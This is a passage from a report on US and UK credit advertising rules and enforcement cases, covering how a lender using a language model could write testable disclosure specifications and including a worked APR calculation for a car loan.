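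| Cowboy Toyota | No down payment (in Spanish) | Limits in fine-print English | FTC Act, Truth in Lending Act | Order on future advertising |

The figure for Ramey comes from Auto Finance News' *FTC Hits Dealership a Second Time for Ad Disclosures on Finance Terms*. The three dealers that paid had all broken earlier orders, while the others only had to change their advertising. The sums therefore reflect a dealer's history as much as how bad the advertisement was.

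Ramey's fine print gave the down payment, the number of months and the APR. A checker that read only the words would probably have passed it. The FTC objected that viewers would not notice the down payment. In another Ramey advertisement, an eleven-line block of credit terms appeared for two seconds. The same problem can arise on a website. In a 2015 sweep, the FTC (2015) objected to disclaimers that people had to scroll down to see, and a small chat window could easily require the same scrolling.

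Any company whose model writes in several languages could repeat Cowboy Toyota's mistake. If a lender's lawyers have approved one English disclosure, the system might translate the offer but attach the disclosure unchanged. The FTC's order requires the dealer to state important limits in the same language as the offer.

A lawyer quoted by Auto Finance News said the FTC's position is that a seller cannot "cure" a transaction that began with a misleading advertisement, even if the buyer later signs every disclosure.

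### False figures and unavailable terms

From 2012 to 2015, LendUp used a faulty calculation tool that understated the APR on some California loans, in most cases by more than the legal tolerance. The errors were in loan contracts, not advertisements, but they show how a regulator may view a software error. The Bureau found that LendUp had not taken reasonable steps to check the tool before or while using it, and ordered it to test its APR calculations regularly. A lender that let an untested language model state rates would be in a similar position.

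LendUp also advertised a "ladder", on which customers who repaid on time and took financial courses could move up to larger and cheaper loans. It advertised the top two levels nationwide but until 2015 offered them only in California. The CFPB acted again in 2021, alleging that tens of thousands of customers had climbed the ladder without qualifying for larger loans. Reg Report (2021) described a proposed order that would stop the company from lending.

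Southwest Kia had a similar problem with a television advertisement aimed at people with repossessions or foreclosures. It offered cars for $250 a month, based on a 4.25% APR that few, if any, of those customers could get. Other buyers may have qualified for that rate. The home-equity lender in Burns's account made the opposite error. It meant to give every borrower the discounted rate, but staff never set it up properly in the lender's systems.

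### Misleading impressions

In 2018, the FTC alleged that LendingClub, another online lender, promised "no hidden fees" while deducting hundreds or even thousands of dollars from loans before paying them out. LendingClub paid $18 million in 2021 to settle that claim and a claim that it had misled people about whether their applications were approved, according to the FTC. The settlement requires it to disclose the amount of any up-front fee and how much the borrower will receive.

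A misleading claim can also rest on real data. In 2018 the FTC alleged that the online lender SoFi had exaggerated its customers' average savings from refinancing student loans by leaving some groups of customers out of the average. SoFi accepted an order but made no payment. Its advertisements would have passed a check against the company's own savings figure.

### Recent cases about car prices and fees

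The FTC's largest recent dealer cases are about the price of the car. According to Mondaq, the agency and Illinois announced a $20 million settlement in December 2024 with Leader Automotive Group, which operated ten dealerships, over alleged breaches of the FTC Act and state law. The same month, the FTC and Maryland sued Lindsay Automotive Group for advertising prices that few buyers could get. In a sample of sales from 2020 to 2023, 88% of buyers paid more than the advertised price, and the average difference was over $2,000.

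Lindsay settled in April 2026. The FTC announced that Lindsay will pay Maryland a $3.1 million penalty and that customers who were charged more than $75 million in total may be eligible for refunds. Lindsay must also disclose the total price of each car, excluding only government charges. The lawsuit relied on the FTC Act and Maryland's consumer protection law and made no Regulation Z claim. The allegation most closely related to credit was that staff falsely told customers they had to finance through the dealership to get the advertised price.

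Manchester City Nissan, in Connecticut, agreed in August 2026 to pay $4 million for refunds. *Attorney General Tong, Federal Trade Commission Announce $4 Million Settlement* (Connecticut Attorney General, 2026) describes buyers who had to pay to "certify" used cars that the dealer had already advertised as certified. The dealer called some of these charges "inspection" fees, and the lawsuit relied on the FTC Act and Connecticut's unfair trade practices law (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026).

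In March 2026, the month before Lindsay settled, the FTC sent letters to 97 dealer groups about advertised prices. The FTC's *Warning Letter* lists six illegal practices, including leaving out required fees, ignoring a required down payment, and making the price depend on dealer financing. The agency told recipients that it had not concluded they were doing any of these things.

These cases still matter for a system that writes credit offers. If the price in the dealer's data omits an $800 mandatory fee, a monthly payment calculated from that price will be too low, no matter how well the model follows Regulation Z. But counting them as credit disclosure cases would make Regulation Z enforcement look much more common than it is.

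### Statements that discourage applicants

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bans statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying for credit. The prohibited bases include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The ban has long covered advertisements and conversations. One of the Bureau's traditional examples is telling someone who mentions being retired not to bother applying.

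The best-known case concerned Townstone Financial, a small mortgage company in Chicago that promoted itself through a radio show and podcast. The CFPB sued in 2020 over remarks such as calling weekends on the city's South Side "hoodlum weekend", which it said would discourage Black people from applying. A district judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the Act mentions only "applicants", and people who were discouraged had never applied. A federal appeals court reversed the dismissal in July 2024, and Townstone agreed that November to pay $105,000.

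Under new leadership, the Bureau asked the court in March 2025 to cancel the settlement and return the money, but the judge refused. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed to narrow the ban to statements that the lender knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Under the proposal, encouraging one group to apply would not count as discouraging the others. General remarks about a neighbourhood, like those in the Townstone case, would be much harder to challenge. Whichever version applies when the advertisement runs, "Don't bother applying, you're retired" would still be a problem, so a lender can test for that kind of statement.

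### Who is enforcing the rules now

The CFPB has pulled back the most. In 2025 it dropped many pending lawsuits, and in an April memo it told staff to halve the number of examinations and leave more work to the states. Mortgages and harm to service members and veterans remained among its priorities, so mailers like Sovereign's fit those priorities better than a credit card banner does. Congress also nearly halved the bureau's funding cap that year.

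The FTC is active, mainly on car prices. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down its detailed rule on dealers' sales practices because the agency had skipped an early stage of public notice. Crowell & Moring's *Auto Dealers* (2026) points out that the court did not approve of the practices, and describes the warning letters as a sign of renewed federal attention. The law firm adds that such letters often come before lawsuits.

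Armstrong (2026) observes in *FTC Shows No Signs of Letting Up on Enforcement Actions* that the FTC now tends to bring its dealer cases jointly with state attorneys general. One practical reason is that in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of obtaining refunds directly through the courts, and state laws can fill part of that gap. States also act alone. Crowell & Moring cites two examples, neither about missing credit disclosures. New York obtained $3.2 million from eight dealers over unlawful fees on leased cars, and Connecticut reached a $1.5 million settlement with the online dealer Carvana.

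### Which errors a model is likely to make

As of early December 2026, no US agency appears to have brought a case over credit advertising written by a language model. One of the closer FTC cases concerned Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce false customer reviews. The FTC settled the case in 2024 and set the order aside in December 2025. Any view of which of the five errors a model is most likely to make is therefore a judgement based on how models work and what information they are given.

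Missing disclosures are probably the most likely error. People ask for short headlines and catchy posts, and an APR with a repayment schedule makes copy longer and duller. A model may write a correct advertisement and then drop the APR when someone asks it to cut the text by half. A lender that fine-tunes a model on its old advertisements could make this worse, because the model may learn to omit terms that those advertisements put in fine print, even when the new format has no fine print.

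A model is likely to produce false figures when its source data are incomplete. If it receives Sovereign's 2.75% interest rate but not the points and fees, it cannot calculate the right APR, and it may label the interest rate as the APR. Giving the model the finished APR removes most of the calculation, but the model may still copy the figure from the wrong row.

A model is also likely to advertise unavailable terms, because the prompt rarely includes the facts that determine availability. A model given a national product list would have repeated LendUp's mistake in every state outside California. Phrases such as "bad credit OK" are common in loan advertising, and a model asked to sound welcoming might add one without knowing the lender's credit requirements.

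Misleading impressions vary more in how likely a model is to produce them. A model could easily write "no hidden fees" because it is a stock phrase, or call a rate "fixed" because it is fixed for five years. It is much less likely to imitate a VA certificate unless someone asks it to. In the Lindsay case, according to the complaint, the company's president told colleagues that "we never deliver the vehicle anywhere near the stated price". A model that copied that price exactly would have been following its instructions.

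Openly discouraging statements seem unlikely in advertisements, because advertisers want applications and developers train models to avoid prejudice. They are more plausible in conversation. If a customer mentions being 71 and asks about a 30-year mortgage, a chatbot might candidly reply that lenders are unlikely to approve a loan at that age. The reply sounds considerate, but it is very close to the Bureau's example of the retired applicant.

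### What a record of prosecuted cases cannot show

Nobody can work out an overall error rate from these cases, because they don't include the lawful advertisements. Sovereign sent millions of letters, and hundreds of thousands of them broke the law, but the Bureau picked that company because it suspected a problem. Lindsay's 88% has a proper denominator, but it describes one dealer group that two agencies chose to sue.

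The mix of cases also depends on what agencies look for. The VA's concerns led to nine mortgage cases in one year, and the FTC's current interest in total prices has led to a series of fee cases. Neither series shows that the error had become more common. Consumers generally cannot sue under the Truth in Lending Act over an advertisement alone, so violations can continue unrecorded when agencies turn to other subjects. Bank examiners also find many errors, but their reports are confidential, which is why Burns's examples are anonymous.

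Competitors and regulators can find copies of printed and broadcast advertisements, but a chatbot's unlawful sentence may reach only one customer, who probably doesn't know the rule it breaks.

Enforcement cases also tend to involve errors that make credit look cheaper than it is, because those errors harm customers and advertisers are tempted to make them. A model that picks a figure from the wrong row does so by accident, so it may overstate the APR as often as it understates it. Regulation Z's tolerance applies in both directions, so an APR that is half a point too high is also a violation, although none of the cases above involved one.

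## Turning the rules into a specification that can be tested

Before a lender can test its model for the errors seen in enforcement cases, it needs a *specification*, which is a written set of testable requirements for the model's output. One such requirement could be "If the text gives a monthly payment, it must also give an APR within one-eighth of a percentage point of the true rate." Anyone checking a banner against the loan's terms should reach the same answer. "Comply with Regulation Z" is too vague to test, because two careful reviewers could apply it to the same banner and disagree.

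*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how language models apply rules with chained exceptions, traces the practice of writing law as logic to a 1986 program that expressed the British Nationality Act 1981 in the programming language Prolog. Credit advertising rules look like good candidates for this approach because they are shorter than a nationality statute and come with dozens of official examples.

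### The closed-end rule as logic

A program that applies the closed-end trigger rule needs three inputs. One is the text of the offer. Another is the product data, meaning the type of credit, the price, the payment schedule, the fees and whether the rate can rise. The last is the medium. The rule then reads:

```
IF the text states, or lets a reader readily work out, any of
     - a downpayment above zero (sales on credit only)
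     - the number of payments or the repayment period
     - the amount of any payment
     - the amount of any finance charge

THEN the text must state
     - the downpayment, if there is one
     - the repayment terms for the whole loan,
       including any balloon payment
     - the APR, under that name
     - that the APR may increase, if it may

EXCEPT that
     - a web page or catalogue may put these terms in one table,
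       if each trigger term points to it
     - radio and television may give the APR information
       and a toll-free number
```

Leaving the exceptions aside, an advertisement complies if it contains no triggers or if it correctly states every disclosure that the product requires. The required disclosures are determined by the product data, so the same sentence can be lawful for one loan and unlawful for another. "48 payments of $240, 6.9% APR" is complete for a fixed-rate loan with no downpayment. For a variable-rate loan, it lacks the required warning that the APR may increase, although the CFPB does not require that warning if the rate would rise only because the borrower paid late or defaulted.

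### Triggers without the trigger words

Most of the difficulty is in the first block, where the program has to recognise a trigger. A simple word search would miss some of the CFPB's examples. "Total move-in costs of $800" counts as stating a downpayment. "30-year mortgage" counts as stating the repayment period, so a lender can trigger the full disclosures just by naming its product. The required disclosures vary in wording too. "10% cash required from buyer" adequately states the downpayment, but a checker that looked for the word "downpayment" would reject it.

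Checking for implied triggers also takes arithmetic. Suppose an advertisement reads, "A $15,000 car, nothing down, $17,940 to pay in all." It gives no payment amount, number of months or finance charge, but subtracting the price from the total shows that the credit costs $2,940. The Bureau's numerical examples of implied triggers each take a single step like this, and it doesn't say how many steps to expect of a reader. The specification must therefore set a number. One step is the minimum, and a cautious lender might choose two.

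Negative statements need separate tests for closed-end and open-end credit. "No downpayment" triggers no disclosures in a closed-end advertisement, because the closed-end rule lists *amounts* and the CFPB's commentary adds that the downpayment trigger applies only if the lender actually requires a downpayment. "No annual membership fee" triggers the full set of disclosures for a credit card, because the CFPB's open-end rule covers account-opening terms whether the advertiser states them or denies them. The closed-end test therefore checks whether the text gives a value above zero, while the open-end test checks whether the text mentions the subject at all.

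Even the open-end test has exceptions that depend on facts outside the text. A membership fee is not a trigger if customers must pay it whether or not the plan includes credit, as at a warehouse club that also issues a card. The phrase "small monthly service charge on the remaining balance" has no number but is still a trigger, because it describes how the lender works out a finance charge. The phrase "You may skip your January payment" is not a trigger.

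The medium can also determine how recent a rate must be. Under the CFPB's commentary, an advertisement for a variable-rate home-equity line that gives a promotional rate must also give a "reasonably current" version of the ordinary rate. For a letter, that means an index rate in effect within 60 days before mailing, and for an email, within 30 days before sending. On a website, the rate must be current when the public views it. A web page can therefore break the rule without being edited, so the specification must include the date as an input and the lender must repeat the check after publication.

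### One advertisement worked through

A dealer might advertise a $15,000 car with the words "No money down, $299 a month for 60 months." In this example, the price includes taxes, the loan covers all of it, and the first payment is due a month after the sale.

"$299 a month" is the amount of a payment, and "60 months" is the period of repayment. Either one triggers the disclosures. If the ad also gives the $15,000 price, it implies a third trigger, the finance charge, because 60 payments of $299 total $17,940, which is $2,940 more than the price. "No money down" does not trigger the disclosures.

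The dealer must then state the downpayment, the repayment terms and the APR, where they apply. There is no downpayment here. (The CFPB's *§ 1026.18 Content of disclosures* similarly lets a seller delete the reference to a downpayment in a loan contract if there isn't one.) The advertisement already gives the repayment terms for the whole loan, so only the APR is missing.

The CFPB's *Appendix J to Part 1026* sets out how to calculate it. Each month the lender adds interest to the unpaid balance and subtracts the payment. The APR is the monthly rate that brings the balance to exactly zero after the last payment, multiplied by twelve. Equivalently, it is the rate at which the 60 payments are worth $15,000 on the day of the sale. With *i* as the monthly rate:

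```
15,000 = 299/(1+i) + 299/(1+i)^2 + ... + 299/(1+i)^60

       = 299 × [1 − (1+i)^−60] / i
```

No rearrangement gives *i* directly, so a program tries values and narrows them down.

| Monthly rate tried | Value of the 60 payments on the day of sale |
|---|---|
| 0.6000% | $15,028 |
| 0.6100% | $14,986 |
| 0.6066% | $15,000 |

Twelve times 0.6066% is 7.28%. At that rate the first month's interest is about $91, and the other $208 of the payment reduces the debt. The compliant version is "No money down, $299 a month for 60 months, 7.28% APR." The tolerance of one-eighth of a point also allows 7.2%, 7.3% or 7.4%, but not 7.5%.

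Now suppose the buyer must also pay a $500 loan fee at signing. The fee is a *prepaid finance charge*, which the lender subtracts to find the *amount financed*, the net credit that the borrower really receives. In the CFPB's example, a $2,500 loan with a $40 fee paid separately has an amount financed of $2,460. Here the figure falls from $15,000 to $14,500 while the payments stay the same:

```
14,500 = 299 × [1 − (1+i)^−60] / i

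i = 0.7263% a month        APR = 12 × i = 8.72%
```

The fee raises the APR by 1.44 percentage points, more than eleven times the one-eighth-point tolerance. A $45 fee would be enough to make "7.28% APR" unlawful. The rules allow larger errors in mortgage disclosures. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.22* gives the example of a lender that wrongly leaves a $75 fee out of a mortgage's finance charge, and treats the resulting APR as accurate even if it falls outside that tolerance.

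With the fee, the version that ends in "8.72% APR" passes every check in the trigger rule, but a buyer who reads "No money down" still has to bring $500 to the dealership. The fee doesn't reduce the price of the car, so it is not a downpayment, but few buyers would care about the distinction. If the dealer added the fee to the loan instead, at the same interest rate, "No money down" would be true, but the payment would be about $309, which makes "$299" false. The trigger rule catches neither mistake. Comparing the ad with the product data would catch the false payment, but someone has to judge whether "No money down" is deceptive.

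### What belongs in code

The worked example suggests a division of labour for this advertisement.

| Part of the offer | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
| $299, 60 months, 7.28% | Code, from the product data |
| Choice of required disclosures | Code, from the trigger rule |
| Wording of the disclosures | Fixed sentences that a lawyer has approved |
| "No money down" | A phrase that code allows only if nothing is due at signing |
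| Headline, description of the car, tone | The model |

The last row needs checking too, because a model can create a trigger by accident. If it describes the offer as "less than $10 a day", it has stated the amount of a payment in new units, even if code supplied every official figure. So the trigger rule has to run on the finished text.

Research on tax returns supports giving the calculation to code. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested models on returns prepared by accountants. Working directly from the instructions, GPT-6 got 38% of the 2025 returns entirely right, or 66% with web search. When it first turned the tax forms into a program that did the calculations, the share rose to 95%, and rounds of testing and repair brought it to 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 40% to just 52.5% with an untested program, and reached 95% only after it had debugged the program.

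A tax return is much harder to calculate than an APR, and some of its results depend on a chain of 30 earlier steps, so these figures probably exaggerate how often a current model would get the car loan wrong. For a lender, the stronger reason to use code is that it returns the same answer every time and an examiner can rerun it. *FormaFin* (2026), which trained small models to translate financial rules into formulas for a solver, also found that interpreting a rule separately from computing the result can make financial analysis more reliable.

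The tax study shows that tests can miss rules and that the reference program used to check results can be wrong. For 2024, the sample returns that Han and colleagues used for repairs exercised 94.6% of the cells on the forms but only 44% of the branches, which are the alternative paths for unusual taxpayers. Similarly, a lender that tested its specification only on ordinary car loans would never test the balloon-payment rule. The researchers also compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's cells with the reference program and found seven that could give different results. Six were the model's mistakes, and the seventh was an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

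### Coding financial rules at scale

*Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment, which concerns companies listed on the Beijing Stock Exchange. Specialists broke 361 regulations into 1,159 clauses, each with up to four elements: a subject, a condition, a constraint and contextual information. In the worked example, the subject is the dealer, the condition is that the advertisement states a payment, and the constraint is that it must state the APR. The contextual information is the definition of an APR, which is in another section. The specialists also recorded 864 links between clauses, and 61% were references like this one, where one clause needs information from another.

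The team left out extremely ambiguous rules, then wrote Python code only for clauses that suited computation. It drew 68 patterns of logic from these clauses and varied the numbers and constraints to make 307 programming tasks. Because of this selection, the dataset can't be used to estimate what share of financial regulation is codable, and the results below apply to the part that is easier to code. The results are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and count a task as solved if the first program the model wrote passed all the tests.

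| What the model received | All 307 tasks | 58 tasks that required a whole program |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation's text | 52.9% | 0.7% |
| The specialists' structured version | 60.6% | 35.1% |
| The structured version with reasoning steps | 78.1% | 59.4% |

The middle column overstates the model's ability, since 70% of the tasks asked for only one or two missing lines. The last row also overstates it, because expert-checked reasoning steps contain a good part of the solution. Models have become far better at programming since this test, as the tax results suggest, so the percentages are out of date. The rise from 0.7% to 35.1% is still informative, because both rows used the same model and programming task and differed only in the form of the rule.

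Li and colleagues also sorted the failures of a fine-tuned system that turned text into structured rules and then into code. About 45% came from the structuring step, before the system wrote any code, such as confusing a condition with a constraint or losing context. Another 30% involved complicated logic with several thresholds, deadlines or exceptions. Errors in numbers and names, such as dates that were off by one, accounted for 15%, and ordinary programming faults for the remaining 10%. A lender that uses a model to draft its specification should therefore probably have its lawyers concentrate on the structured rules and leave most of the Python to automated tests.

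Those lawyers would need to look for small changes of meaning. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts the errors that models make when reading regulations into five types: thresholds, units, scope, level of obligation ("should" for "shall") and dropped conditions. All five could occur with Regulation Z. For example, if the tolerance of "one-eighth of one percentage point" became "one-eighth of one percent", a checker might allow an APR of 7.28% to be out by only 0.009 percentage points and would reject nearly every rounded figure. If the specification dropped the condition that the lender actually requires a downpayment, the checker would flag every "No money down" offer.

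### What resists coding

A program can partly test for prominence by checking whether an advertisement uses the type sizes and positions that the CFPB accepts for certain offers. An advertisement that passes complies, but one that fails might still comply in some other way, so the program must refer it to a person rather than mark it unlawful.

A lender can avoid most of these referrals by requiring the CFPB's safe layout in its own specification. This restricts design somewhat but gives the lender an exact rule. The method fails where the Bureau has given no measurements. For example, shading or coloration must not obscure the disclosures in an online mortgage advertisement. A program can measure the contrast between text and background, but the commentary sets no minimum.

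The overall impression is harder to specify because it depends on what a reader infers from statements that may each be true. A lender could try to break "misleading" into smaller yes-or-no questions. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) had nine leading models do this for ten provisions of EU law, including the rule on misleading commercial practices. A solver then searched for cases where two versions of the same provision would give different results, and found at least one in about half of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare.

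Some of the disagreements were mistakes. For example, one model required two conditions for a gym's contract term to count as not individually negotiated, when either was enough. Others reflected real disputes among lawyers. The models had only the text of each provision, without official guidance or court decisions. Disagreement also varied so much between provisions that little can be inferred from the overall figure about "misleading". Still, every version was internally logical and would have looked reasonable by itself. Lenders could use the same technique by having two teams write the specification separately and showing a lawyer only the cases where the results differ. Vernie and Grabmair point out that this can't reveal an error that both versions share.

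Dividing the rule into smaller questions still leaves the question of whether an ordinary consumer is likely to be deceived, which no calculation can answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think that only prescriptive rules are easy to turn into code, and that a person has to decide wherever the law calls for judgement. For provisions that call for judgement, the paper favours keeping the legal text, with its ordinary legal meaning, alongside any code.

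### Letting a model judge

A language model could instead read the whole advertisement and decide whether it is misleading. The legal test concerns the effect of language on a reader, and language models are the first programs that can assess this sensibly. A lender that publishes thousands of offers a day can't have a person read each one, so without a model, most texts would realistically not be judged at all. A model can also apply a rule that nobody has broken into steps. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a small model, trained on material from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, that outperformed much larger general models at detecting non-compliant exchanges. The same training method also worked for individual institutions' policies, using only the text of those policies.

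The first objection is that irrelevant details easily sway these judgements. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models monitor simulated trading for market manipulation. When the researchers removed names that hinted at each trader's role, the models' F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. (An F1 score combines the share of real violations that a checker flags with the share of its flags that are correct.) In another test, Claude Fable accepted more orders that broke the rules when it also saw the traders' reasons for placing them. Market surveillance differs greatly from advertising, but a generator can easily supply a persuasive reason for its own copy, so a lender would be wise to keep such reasons away from the judge.

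A model is also an imperfect substitute for a consumer. Given the text of Ramey's television advertisement, a model processes all eleven lines of the credit terms, which viewers saw for two seconds, and flags no problem. Instructing it to imagine a hurried viewer may help, but the effect is hard to measure because there are few official rulings on deception to compare its answers with. The judge in the Tate's Auto case would not rule on deception without a trial, and most other cases settled.

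These objections are strongest when the model gets the whole advertisement and a single broad question. Luo and colleagues found that explicit checking reduced Claude Fable's errors about the traders' reasons, which suggests asking narrower questions and supplying the relevant facts. For the car loan, the specification might ask, "Would someone who read only the headline expect to pay nothing at signing?" and have code supply the fact that the buyer owes $500. A person would review the doubtful answers, at least until the lender knew how often the model was right.

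Once a person has settled such a question, the answer can often be written as code. A program can check the rule "Never write 'No money down' if any payment is due at signing" using only the text and the product data. The CFPB set a similar rule for the word "prequalified" in its order against Sovereign. Adding rules this way leaves fewer questions to the model each year, although copywriters and their models will keep producing new phrases that nobody has ruled on.

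## Keeping up with rules that differ and change

The specification for the $299 car loan would fail in Britain, starting with the APR. Suppose a British dealer sells a £15,000 car on the same terms, with nothing down and 60 monthly payments of £299. The monthly rate is still 0.6066%, but the two countries turn it into a yearly figure differently. Regulation Z multiplies it by twelve, while the British formula compounds it:

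```
US:  12 × 0.6066%           = 7.28%
UK:  (1 + 0.006066)^12 − 1  = 7.53%, or 7.5% to one decimal place
```

The gap is about twice the American tolerance, and it is much larger on short loans. In the consultation paper *CONC 3* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer credit in the United Kingdom, gives the example of someone who borrows £100 for 30 days at the maximum legal rate of 0.8% a day. The borrower repays £124, and the APR is about 1,270%. The American method would give about 292%. A language model has learned from advertisements in both countries, and the label "APR" doesn't show which formula produced the number.

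### The United Kingdom's rules

The British rules are in chapter 3 of the FCA's Consumer Credit Sourcebook (CONC 3). Its broad standard is that a firm's promotions and other communications with customers must be "clear, fair and not misleading". This standard applies to a chatbot's reply even if the reply is personal, whereas the advertising rules in Regulation Z might not.

CONC 3 also contains exact rules with their own triggers. An advertiser must give a *representative APR* if the promotion does any of the following:

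- suggests that credit is open to people who might expect a refusal, as in "poor credit accepted";
- compares the credit favourably with something else, even implicitly, as in "best rates";
- offers an incentive to apply, such as a gift or, depending on the context, a fast decision.

None of these phrases contains a figure or would trigger disclosures for an American car loan. Even a company's trading name or web address can be a trigger.

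An advert that states an interest rate, or any amount relating to the cost of the credit, must include a longer disclosure called a *representative example*. For the British car loan, it would give the cash price of £15,000, no advance payment, credit of £15,000 over 60 months at a fixed 7.28% a year, repayments of £299, a total of £17,940 and a representative APR of 7.5%. It would also list any other charges. The advertiser must show these items together and give each equal prominence. For a credit card, which has no fixed term, the advertiser may leave out the duration, the total and the repayments.

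According to the FCA, an advertiser who includes an APR when no trigger requires it must also add the whole representative example. A cautious instruction such as "always include the APR" can therefore create a breach. A model trained mostly on American text could easily miss this requirement.

### The 51% test

Many lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so they have no single APR to advertise. For an APR to be representative, the lender must reasonably expect at least 51% of the people who borrow in response to the promotion to get that rate or a lower one. Suppose a lender expects 100 people to borrow after seeing an advertisement, 40 of them at 9.9%, 20 at 14.9% and 40 at 24.9%. The lender can't advertise 9.9% as its representative APR because only 40% would get it, but it can advertise 14.9% because 60% would get that rate or a lower one.

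The test applies to the people who borrow *as a result of that promotion*. If a model changes the headline to "Poor credit accepted", the advertisement will probably attract more high-risk borrowers. If 25 borrowers then get 9.9%, 20 get 14.9% and 55 get 24.9%, only 45% get 14.9% or better, and an advertised figure of 14.9% would fail the test although the loan is the same. A lender whose model writes fifty versions for fifty audiences arguably needs fifty forecasts, because neither the text nor the rate sheet shows what rates those borrowers will get. The FCA expects firms to keep records that support their figures.

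Up to 49% of borrowers can still pay more than the advertised rate. In the FCA's 2024 survey, 13% of people who had applied for regulated credit in the previous two years said they had received an offer on completely unreasonable terms. Among those who could say how the rate compared with the advertised one, 80% said it was higher. Some consumer organisations want the threshold returned to 66%, its level until 2010. The FCA has suggested keeping 51% but making lenders also show their highest APR. Because the threshold may change, a specification should store it as an editable setting instead of hard-coding it.

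### What Britain changed in 2026

The FCA consulted on CONC 3 from 29 April to 17 June 2026, according to the web page for *CP26/15* (2026). Its main reason for reform was the Consumer Duty, a set of broad obligations in force since July 2023. The Duty requires firms to communicate in ways customers are likely to understand, and to test and monitor whether they do. The FCA thought the Duty made many of CONC 3's detailed rules unnecessary. It proposed deleting rules, but only invited discussion of the APR because it considered the evidence for alternatives too weak.

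The final rules came in policy statement PS26/24 on 20 November. Most took effect three days later, according to Business Quarter's *FCA simplifies rules for consumer credit advertising* (2026).

| Subject | Old rule | Position after PS26/24 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted expressions | Phrases such as "interest free" and "no deposit" allowed only on set conditions | Deleted |
| Consumer credit secured on land | A separate set of detailed rules, including warnings | Deleted |
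| One APR for every borrower | The advertiser had to call it "representative" | The word is optional |
| Security or a guarantee | The advertiser had to mention it if the lender might require it | From 23 February 2027, only if the lender requires it or is likely to |
| "Clear, fair and not misleading" | Required | Kept |
| Representative APR where rates vary | Required when triggered | Kept |

The FCA had said in April that it wanted to keep the general standard, even though the Duty covers the same ground, because consumers can sue over a breach of the standard but not over a breach of the Duty.

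A lender that wrote its tests from the April paper would have made three mistakes. The FCA had proposed dropping the statement about security whenever the need for it depended on the customer's circumstances, but the final rule keeps it where security is likely. The FCA had only raised the word "representative" as a question for discussion. It had also planned to give firms three months before any of the changes took effect.

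Deleting the restricted expressions turned some exact rules into matters of judgement. An advertiser used to be allowed to write "no deposit" only if the customer made no advance payment, which a program can check against the product data. Now the advertiser has to judge whether the phrase would mislead. It can still keep the old check as a house rule, because the FCA said that practices that complied with the old rules would still comply. The FCA estimated that reading the changes and comparing them with current practice would cost 25,612 firms, most of them small, a total of £7.33 million. It assumed that no firm would need to change its systems significantly.

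The British Competition and Markets Authority also revoked a 2015 order on payday lending the same month, on 4 November, as reported in EconoTimes' *UK Revokes 2015 Payday Lending Order After Competition Review* (2026). The order had included disclosure duties for online lenders.

### An experiment on cost disclosure

*Navigating the Disclosure Trade-off* (Sheth, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that FCA researchers ran with 14,766 UK adults to inform the discussion of APRs. Each participant compared three pairs of invented fixed-term loans and tried to pick the loan in each pair that would cost less in total, with a bonus for correct answers. Everyone saw the amount and length of each loan, but participants were randomly assigned to six groups that saw different cost information.

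The first row below gives the share of correct answers when participants saw only APRs. The other rows give the change from that share in percentage points, and a dash means there was no statistically significant effect.

| Cost information | Loans of equal length | Different lengths, lower APR cheaper | Different lengths, higher APR cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| APR only | Over 80% | Over 80% | 17% |
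| APR and total repayable | +4 | +7 | +53 |
| APR and a note that length affects cost | – | −3 | – |
| APR and repayment per £1 borrowed | – | −3 | +35 |
| APR for one loan, total and monthly payments for the other | −40 | −15 | +31 |

The sixth group saw the APR, the total and the monthly payment, and did no better than the group that saw just the APR and the total. Most people seem to have used a shortcut. Of those who saw only APRs, 61% always chose the loan with the lower APR, which is a mistake when a short loan with a high APR costs less than a long one with a low APR. Adding the total prevented many of these mistakes, but 25% of the people who saw it still picked the wrong loan in the hardest pair.

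The mixed group matters most for machine-written advertising. If lenders could choose their own measures, each lender's model might write an offer that is clear on its own, but customers would still struggle to compare two of them. The FCA also expects that some firms would choose whichever measure made their product look best. The experiment probably understates the difficulty of real shopping, where people are less attentive and nobody pays them for the right answer. It also left out credit cards, so it provides little evidence about products whose total cost depends on how the customer uses them.

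### Flexible or exact disclosure

UK Finance, the trade body for banks and other lenders, supports flexibility. It argues that the Duty already covers many of the rules the FCA proposed to delete, and that simpler rules would help on digital channels where space is short. It also wants lenders to be allowed to use other cost measures where customers understand them better. Responsible Finance's *Rethinking financial promotions* (2026) makes a similar case for community lenders. It argues that most borrowers want to know the total cost and whether they can afford the repayments, and cites a test by Plain Numbers and ClearScore in which removing the APR and the representative example nearly tripled comprehension.

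Plain Numbers and ClearScore tested whether people understood the cost of a loan, while the FCA tested whether they could tell which of two loans was cheaper, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A plain statement of the total can help people understand what one loan costs even as the loss of a common measure makes it harder to compare two.

In *Credit advertising and the FCA*, the Centre for Responsible Credit argues for keeping the APR because a yearly rate counters marketing such as "a few pounds a week". It says that removing the APR from short-term loans would hide the burden of repayments on a household. It agrees that the APR is not enough alone and wants the total repayable shown beside it. For written loan advertisements, the FCA's experiment supports this combination more strongly than any other it tested. The case is weaker for radio. Radiocentre, the commercial radio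 industry's body, found that listeners remembered three to four times as much when the credit information was simpler, although its members would gain from shorter disclosures.

An exact rule is easier for a lender using a model to satisfy, because code can supply and check the required figures. Under a flexible rule, code can still confirm that each figure is correct, but not that it was the right one to show. For that, the lender would need evidence from its own customers. It would also have to decide in advance which figures to show, because a model that shows one customer the monthly payment and another the total is producing two different disclosures, and testing whether customers understand one doesn't establish whether they understand the other.

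### New duties in the European Union

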